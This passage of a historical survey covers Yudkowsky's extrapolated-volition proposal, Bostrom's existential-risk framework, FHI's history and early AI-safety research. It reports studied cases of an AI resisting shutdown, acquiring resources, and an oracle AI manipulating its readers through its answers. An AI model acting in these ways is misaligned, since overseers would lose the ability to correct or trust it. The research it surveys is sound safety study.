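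People's wishes might never converge, but Yudkowsky argued that many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and that extrapolation removes these. He also expected hatreds to cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, while Gandhi's love for everyone adds to Martin Luther King's. But hatreds cancel only when the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and a large majority's contempt for a small minority would add up just as love does. If no agreement appeared, the AI could try extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps. If that failed too, it had to conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the required sense, and stop. Yudkowsky set no threshold for how much agreement counts as coherence, a question that Burden and colleagues raise.

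The answer may also depend on the method of extrapolation. In the village, the result changes if the AI gives Carl's grudge more weight than his shame about it. Yudkowsky wanted each person's own volition to determine which of their desires count, but the programmers still have to write the procedure that finds this out. He conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He accepted this ("okay. Whatever") provided that people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". This is a weak answer, because the procedure is meant to work out what a nice place would be.

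Yudkowsky was stricter about programmers who kept trying new definitions until they liked the outcome. He would allow them about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

### Whose minds count

Yudkowsky's first program would extrapolate the volition of all living humans. He described the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and tested the principle by imagining that al-Qaeda was building the AI. He would advise al-Qaeda's programmers to distrust their present beliefs and to include everyone, not just Muslims. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he should follow it.

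Samantha Atkins, an SL4 subscriber, suggested that a rare group of wiser people might have a better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to learn what "wiser" means from somebody, and that programmers who supplied their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy.

An alternative to extrapolating humanity collectively was to give each person their own wish. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out any effect on a person without consent, a view close to the Sysop Scenario of 2001. By 2004 he was less sure, partly because of infants. A six-month-old does not aim to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated the infant alone might produce a "super-infant" instead of an adult human. He also argued that a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but that people extrapolated separately could never agree to rewrite the whole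 system. Chimpanzees would have no say at first, but extrapolated humanity could decide to include them.

Yudkowsky saw a danger in majority rule. If 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, or to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility". Another subscriber, Christian Rovner, objected that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn of such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten himself he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights, but he refused to put one in the first program, so a minority's protection depended on someone having the power to stop the process.

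### The veto and the computation

The "Last Judge" would be a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only answer yes or no. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust the result.

He also saw a difficulty with the judge. Many Americans of 1800 would have found the America of 2000 appalling, including its interracial marriages, and a good future might horrify people today in the same way. A judge who vetoed whatever was shocking would block moral progress, but one who assumed that shocking changes were progress might approve a disaster. He left open whether the AI needed a judge at all, pending further theory.

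Nobody knew how to compute any of this. Yudkowsky said that it would be hopeless to write it as an ordinary program, and that only an AI with general intelligence could learn to do it. He thought rough estimates might be enough, because a population can be easier to predict than a person. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without knowing how any one of them would vote. That could be enough for "emergency first aid", his term for the limited help he expected humanity to want, but the proposal would fail if the estimates were too spread out.

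A more awkward possibility was that an accurate enough model of a person would itself be a person, whom the AI would create and delete during its calculations. He wanted to forbid such models, but worried that the ban would bias the results, especially about which simulations are conscious. He left the problem open, writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

### What he withdrew and what he kept

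Yudkowsky revised the proposal two days after drafting it. The first version required more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if humanity's remote future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecake but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. He then decided that this caution would make it too hard to replace the initial dynamic, the programmers' first attempt. He moved the rules out of it, except where they would not obstruct rewriting it, and left both versions in the text. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

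He also claimed no moral authority for the result and said people would have no duty to change their opinions to match it. The paper describes what he wanted but not how to build it, so Burden and colleagues read it as a design philosophy.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky still defended the idea that an AI should act on whatever has the most coherent support among humanity's extrapolated wishes. Institute researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm later presented the general aim to academic readers in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, which discusses programming an AI to pursue what people want before it improves itself beyond their control.

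## Existential risk as a category of study

Yudkowsky's designs dealt with a single danger, a superintelligence with the wrong goals. In 2002 Nick Bostrom grouped that danger with nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts because, he argued, humanity would get no second chance after any of them. He called them existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

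### Leslie's odds and Joy's alarm

The philosopher John Leslie had already surveyed the threats, from pollution to nuclear war, in his 1996 book *The End of the World*. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes his estimate that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". In *The end is nigh*, published that February, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction over the same period at about 5% and then raised it to 40%. He raised it because of the "doomsday argument", which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised.

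Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity dies out soon, perhaps 200 billion will ever live, but if it spreads through space, the total might be 200 trillion. Someone who thinks of themselves as a random pick from all humans has a 50% chance of being among the first 100 billion if humanity dies out soon, and a 0.05% chance if it spreads through space. Being born this early is therefore evidence for early extinction. If that person starts out 5% confident of early extinction, they should end up 98% confident by Bayes' theorem.

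Leslie stopped far short of that, so neither of his figures came directly from the formula. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) also sets out a well-known reply. If people should think of themselves as picked at random from everyone who might have existed, they are also a thousand times more likely to exist in a history with a thousand times more people. The two factors cancel, and the risk goes back to 5%.

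In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology differ from nuclear weapons because they can copy themselves and because a small group could make them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. Joy thought that defences against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, but recognized that robotics and genetics would be harder to police because companies wanted to sell them.

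In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. The failure of both forecasts is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it doesn't show that the dangers Joy described are small.

### Bostrom's definition and four classes

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thanked both Leslie and Joy. The paper grew out of a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. It sorts risks by scope, which is how many people they affect, and by intensity, which is how badly they affect each person:

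| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four classes and defined three of them using the word "posthuman", which refers to a civilization whose members have far exceeded present human capacities.

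| Class | What happens | Bostrom's examples | His view of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Misused nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus | The main concern |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that halts progress | Much lower than for a bang |
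| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but realizes only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A superintelligence that carries out faulty goals, a world run to suit one uploaded mind | Substantial |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value | Competition that eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything but expansion | Significant |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. In his example of the AI danger, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

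Bostrom's classes depend on a view of humanity's purpose. If healthy, peaceful people lived on Earth for a million years without ever exceeding present human capacities, he would have to call this a crunch, though someone who doesn't share his transhumanism might call it a success. He admitted the difficulty only for shrieks, which nobody can identify without knowing what is desirable.

Existential risks belong to a wider category, global catastrophic risks, which also covers worldwide disasters from which humanity might recover. A disaster is existential if it permanently destroys humanity's potential, regardless of how many people it kills. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill millions, but Bostrom did not count it as existential because the damage to humanity's potential would not be permanent. He did count an all-out war between the United States and Russia, because nobody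 could be sure that people would survive it or rebuild civilization afterwards. A Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade would be horrific, but humanity could recover from it. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to make itself permanent would be an existential disaster even if it killed nobody.

### Why trial and error fails, and what to do instead

People learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents through repeated experience. Bostrom gave four reasons why this approach fails for existential risks. Nobody would be in a position to learn from the first disaster. Institutions and instincts formed by smaller disasters may not suit existential risks, and people may not fear something that has never happened. Protection is a global public good, so each country or company gains only a small share of the benefit and tends to spend too little on it.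 Finally, future generations have the most to lose and can't take part in the decision.

Bostrom thought the first human-made existential risk was the 1945 atomic bomb test, because some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but he counted it anyway because people have to act on the probabilities they can estimate at the time.

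Bostrom disagreed with Joy about the remedy. He thought a ban on a profitable technology would probably be violated, and that a single violation could be fatal if the technology copies itself. Giving up technology altogether would be a crunch by his own definition. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as developing vaccines ahead of biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help defend against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had used a similar argument in 2000 to justify his hurry. Bostrom also argued that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, other states should be ready to use force.

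His general rule, which he called "maxipok", was to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with "maximin", which means choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so every action has extinction as its worst case, and maximin would favor enjoying the present as if extinction were imminent. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, because preventing disaster isn't the only moral aim.

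### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the moral argument for this priority. It has four premises:

1. An advanced civilization could support enormous numbers of people across the reachable universe.
2. Their lives would be worth living.
3. An outcome is better the more worthwhile lives it contains, whenever those lives take place.
4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

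To estimate the numbers, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that computers can have minds, he instead assumed ten billion biological people around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

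Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to be a reason for the fastest possible progress, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only part of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Utilitarians should therefore accept very long delays in exchange for slightly better odds of survival. Later writers often use his title for the loss from extinction, although he meant the loss from delay, as the reference page *Astronomical waste* points out.

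The third premise is the easiest to reject. On a person-affecting view, people have duties to those who exist or will exist, but it is no loss to anyone if a possible person is never born. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, extinction would deprive six billion people of about 40 years of life each. That loss is in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not overriding. He replied that people now alive might have at least a 1% chance of living long enough to share in the colonized universe, so they could have an enormous amount to gain. But they would need progress to arrive before they died of old age, so they would have to trade some safety for speed.

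Another objection to the same premise is discounting, which gives future benefits less weight the further away they are. Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could survive "some degree" of it. It would not survive a constant rate of 1% a year, at which a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ such lives weigh less than one present life. Utilitarians usually reject discounting because they think a person's happiness matters just as much if it comes later. Bostrom was not certain that they could keep rejecting it if their actions might affect infinitely many people.

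### Where the estimates came from

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. He had considered both specific dangers and indirect evidence, such as the absence of visible alien civilizations, which could mean that life rarely gets as far as humans have or that technological civilizations tend to destroy themselves.

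Martin Rees, the astronomer who had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the visionary fringe, was more pessimistic about the near term. In *Our Final Hour* (2003) he gave civilization no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. This was also a personal judgement, based on terrorism, laboratory accidents and environmental damage. His estimate can't be compared directly with Leslie's or Bostrom's figure, because civilization could collapse without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential.

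The American judge Richard Posner applied economics to the problem in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) but gave no overall odds. When a probability was unknown, he calculated the one implied by government spending. A government that will pay no more than $1 million a year to remove the risk of a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the annual odds were one in a million. Citizens can then ask whether they believe that figure, though the method can't show that it is right.

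### Three papers on method

Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that it is safe. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that hasn't been destroyed. Even if cosmic disasters sterilized most planets every 10,000 years, people on the surviving planets would find no such disaster in their own past.

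The paper avoids this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. The probability that a region of space escapes disaster for a time *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time between disasters. If *τ* is short, almost all observers live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough to produce late ones. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined that date with a model of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike no more than about once in a billion years. The bound doesn't apply to nuclear war, engineered microbes or other dangers that technology creates.

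In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out a basic error in the first version. The formula works only if a disaster can prevent a planet from forming as well as destroy it afterwards, but an asteroid can't hit a planet that hasn't formed. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in the extended version for spotting loopholes. That version uses old stars and surviving planets to limit the estimated risk from most of the dangers, and needs Earth's formation date mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light.

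Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, estimated how far the same bias could distort the geological record. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and people had a 10% chance of surviving one, about 500 planets would have the eruption and people would survive on 50 of them. People would also live on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high as that record suggests. If nobody could survive a disaster, its absence from the record would be no evidence that it was unlikely.

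The bias affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, but it is smaller where astronomers can also count events elsewhere, such as explosions in other galaxies. Ćirković and colleagues chose the example's numbers for illustration and did not measure the size of the bias for any real hazard.

Even a calculation that avoids this trap may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which a journal published in 2010, considered a safety report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

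*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

An argument might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported one. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is plausible. The paper cites a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of articles if they all received the scrutiny given to the top ones. Experts also make such mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

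Ord and colleagues admitted that the hardest term to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that chance were one in ten million, the reported risk would rise by only about 10%. They applied the method to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that critics feared might create a black hole, and concluded that its latest safety report should not be treated as settling the question. They also explained that adding independent arguments reduces the problem, because one can still hold if another fails.

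### The 2008 conference and its survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. A book of essays called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković with a foreword by Rees, came out at the same time. It covered AI as one danger among many, in a chapter by Yudkowsky.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

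| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
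| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI is the only cause with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median estimate for extinction is a hundred times smaller than the one for a billion deaths.

The survey is weak evidence about the actual risks. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't report how many attendees answered. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and warned that listing dangers separately can push estimates up. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

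### The 2013 restatement

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, likewise cautioned that the 19% might not represent expert opinion. For comparison, he cited the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, compounding to about 9.5% over a century.

The paper replaced bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. It also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. This made the classes less openly transhumanist, though a contented society that never reached maturity would still count as a disaster.

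Bostrom also made the moral argument without assuming space colonies or simulated minds. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Doubts about those technologies do not affect this smaller estimate, but people who see no loss in a life that never begins can still reject the argument.

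## The Future of Humanity Institute and other early existential-risk organizations

Bostrom wrote his first papers on existential risk as a lecturer at Yale and then as a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. In 2005 he continued this work at Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). That year James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and author, gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Oxford used the money to found the James Martin 21st Century School, and a small part of it paid for FHI.

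### A three-year project at Oxford

According to Ough, Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff liked to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point.

The first grant covered a few people for three years. FHI had a website by October 2005 and counted its publications from November. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts three early researchers besides the director, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four researchers by December 2006. Sandberg, one of the first, started in January 2006 after an interview in which he explained some neuroscience to the philosophers and told them he could design websites. He and Bostrom lodged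 in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom collected the rent.

Sandberg's history is the fullest account of these years, though he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough interviewed Sandberg and quotes his history, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. Early documents from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) are a better check. Its founding announcement listed four planned research programmes: global catastrophic risks, "maximizing human potential", the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. It mentioned AI once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology. Sandberg writes in one chapter that AI was a major focus from the earliest days, and in another that it only became a core part of FHI's academic research around 2010; the announcement supports the later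 date.

### Enhancement research as the price of freedom

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford group worked on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other methods to improve abilities such as memory and attention. Sandberg describes the project as a trade in which the researchers delivered what the grant required, wrote papers that other academics would recognize as scholarship, and used the protected time to pursue the questions they cared about. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, so new recruits also had to seem like sensible choices to them.

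In return, Ough reports, nobody had to teach. But the jobs were insecure. FHI used two- or three-year contracts because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired over its whole history.

FHI lost some focus under this arrangement. In a LessWrong comment quoted by Sandberg, an insider explained that FHI lacked private money and had to chase academic grants that came with less relevant work. The insider feared that private donors would then hold that work against FHI.

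The trade explains the paperwork better than it explains the choice of subject. Enhancement already took up two of the four programmes in the founding announcement, before ENHANCE began, and Bostrom and Sandberg were both transhumanists who thought the subject important in itself.

Some of the enhancement papers were about errors in moral judgement. "The Reversal Test" (2006), by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence need a reason why the present level is best. Without one, they may just prefer whatever already exists. Other papers covered different subjects, including one by Savulescu and Sandberg on drugs that might strengthen love and marriage. Timelines Wiki reports that by 2011 FHI's most-cited article was a 2009 survey of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg, so academics were paying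 more attention to this work than to FHI's papers on extinction.

FHI reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations for the period from November 2005 to July 2007. Without the reprints and translations, that is 88 items in 21 months, or 22 each for a director and three researchers, so the total probably includes work by affiliates. Some of FHI's output did not concern the future, such as a volume of essays on Wittgenstein, published in August 2007, that FHI philosopher Guy Kahane co-edited.

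FHI also studied how to reason about questions that have no agreed method for answering them. In 2009, on Overcoming Bias, a blog FHI helped to start, Bostrom proposed a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to their confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. Delegates with 10% of the seats can then win on the issue most important to their theory by conceding others. In a 2011 paper Bostrom classified "information hazards", the harms that can come from spreading true information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.

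The most technical project of the early years was whole brain emulation, copying the structure of a brain into software closely enough that the copy works the same way. Engineers would have to scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a model and run the model on a computer. They would need to know how much biological detail the model must include, but unlike the designers of a seed AI, they would not need a theory of intelligence.

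FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation on 26 and 27 May 2007, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom turned its results into a 130-page roadmap of the technology that each step would require. Sandberg credits the roadmap with seeding a small, specialized research community.

### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Meanwhile the work on enhancement was ending. The EU project had finished in 2008, and Sandberg recalls that AI and other existential risks looked more urgent and that the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions.

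Ough links the change to advances in machine learning in the early 2010s. The dates fit Sandberg's explanation better, because Bostrom had already been working on AI for years when the neural-network results that changed many researchers' minds came in 2012.

The Future of Humanity Institute held its first Winter Intelligence Conference from 14 to 17 January 2011. It required everyone attending the last day's workshop to read about 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript beforehand. The programme described the manuscript as part of a book on the intelligence explosion, so the AI chapter had already become the book's main subject. The workshop's four sessions were called "Leadup", "Powers", "Dynamics" and "Default Outcomes".

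Sandberg calls this FHI's first conference explicitly focused on AI, but about half of it was on other subjects. Philosophers spent Friday on the unity of consciousness, and most of Saturday's talks were about intelligence in groups and in emotions. Sunday's talks were about machine intelligence, with Bostrom speaking on "the control problem" and Yudkowsky on why Friendly AI is "not that simple". Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also spoke. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on an informal poll of the participants.

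In September 2011 the Martin School launched a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology with Bostrom as director, and Stuart Armstrong joined FHI the same month to work on AI safety. In a message to the Extropians list titled *Oxford*, Sandberg (2012) passed on an advertisement for a three-year fellowship in "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI", with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. Daniel Dewey, FHI's second technical researcher on AI safety, arrived that year. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularized nanotechnology, also joined in 2011, although Ough describes him as an early hire.

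Armstrong had already written a report for FHI in 2010 on "utility indifference". An AI with a goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's goals so that it would gain nothing by either preventing or causing a particular event, such as its own shutdown.

In a 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people reading them. Vinge had raised the same worry in 1993.

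Bostrom's paper that year, "The Superintelligent Will", set out two claims that became standard in the field. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, a conclusion Yudkowsky had reached by 2003. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. The second thesis explains how an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could threaten people.

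Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competition between AI projects in *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI report of 2013. Each team in the model can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins everything. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It can also grow when teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions. The model leaves out negotiation and regulation and assumes that the first AI will be decisive, so it describes the effects of a race but is not evidence that one will happen.

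The new technology programme also produced work unrelated to superintelligence. In September 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers could take over 47% of American jobs. Sandberg describes this figure as widely cited and misunderstood.

FHI's second Winter Intelligence event took place at St Anne's College from 8 to 11 December 2012. It began with the annual conference of researchers trying to build AGI, a series chaired by Ben Goertzel, and continued with FHI's own meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI. Bostrom said in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*, that safety and ethics "cannot be sprinkled on later, as mere afterthoughts". In PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, the organizers asked whether anyone could design control methods precise enough to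 become security protocols, and how to keep a field rigorous when it can't run experiments. In a talk that combined two of FHI's interests, Shulman asked whether untrustworthy brain emulations could help make trustworthy ones.

In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook, gave a keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part. That November FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor. Within three years FHI had gone from one AI day at a mixed conference to regular meetings with both established academics and MIRI.

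### The other organizations

FHI was neither the first organization concerned with these dangers nor the only one. The others differed widely in their aims and in how they were organized:

| Organization | Started | Aim | Leading people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat Foundation | 2002 | Safe adoption of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Eric Klien, with a large board of advisers |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | Public awareness and study of advanced nanotechnology | Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder |
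| Lighthill Risk Network | Between 2005 and 2007 | Scientific expertise on risk for insurers and financial firms | Peter Taylor |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Research on the full range of global catastrophic risks | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Academic research on existential risk | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn |

The Lifeboat Foundation relied on well-known names. In *Lifeboat Foundation* (2006), a new member of its scientific advisory board listed fellow advisers including Ray Kurzweil, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. The foundation also gave an annual Guardian Award to people who had warned of future dangers. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006) announced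 that year's winners, Bill Joy and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. In 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation (2007) honoured James Martin for FHI's achievements.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology focused more narrowly on molecular manufacturing, and wanted people to examine the technology's benefits and dangers before it arrived. Both of the center's founders took part in FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The community as a whole was turning its attention away from nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both ranked above AI as a danger in the early 2000s.

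Taylor, an FHI research associate, started the Lighthill Risk Network with FHI's programme on catastrophic risk. Insurers had a commercial interest in rare disasters because they lose money when they misjudge them. FHI later worked directly with Amlin, a reinsurance company, which asked whether it was dangerous for the whole industry to rely on the same few catastrophe models, since an error in one could hit many companies at once. They announced a joint project on the problem in May 2013.

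Oxford cited the Amlin project as evidence of FHI's influence in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a submission to Britain's assessment of university research. The submission also lists Bostrom's advice to the World Economic Forum, a US State Department forum and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. This advisory work shows that officials and companies were interested in his ideas, but it is weaker evidence that anyone changed a policy because of them.

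Baum and Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as an independent think tank. In 2013, with Kelly Hostetler, they published a mathematical model of how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to start a nuclear war. Their work continued the broad approach of the 2008 conference, while FHI was concentrating more on AI.

The Cambridge centre was closest to FHI in form and subject. Price held a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, and Tallinn had co-founded Skype. In *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords*, a late 2012 article in Reason, Price and Tallinn warn against assuming that a more capable intelligence would be like a human one, only cleverer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the centre's founding executive director and travelled between the two cities by bus. Oxford's submission credits Bostrom's work with inspiring the centre, but Rees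 had published *Our Final Hour* nine years before it started.

FHI outlived its original three years because the Martin School extended its grant and then funded the technology programme. University posts gave FHI's researchers salaries and academic standing, which the Lifeboat Foundation could not give its unpaid advisers. But being part of Oxford also made FHI dependent on the Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

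Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's harsher judgement that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Freedom from ordinary academic duties had attracted FHI's first researchers, but it had also kept them at a distance from the people who controlled their contracts. The Cambridge centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation all outlasted FHI.

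## The intelligence explosion and the argument over its speed

The Singularity Institute and FHI feared that an AI able to improve itself would pass human ability so fast that nobody could correct its goals afterwards. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's whole aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good had proposed the mechanism in 1965 but said little about how fast it would run or what goals the machine would have. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro took up those two questions between 2006 and 2008. In late 2008, Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's view of how fast it would happen.

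### Why the goals have to come first

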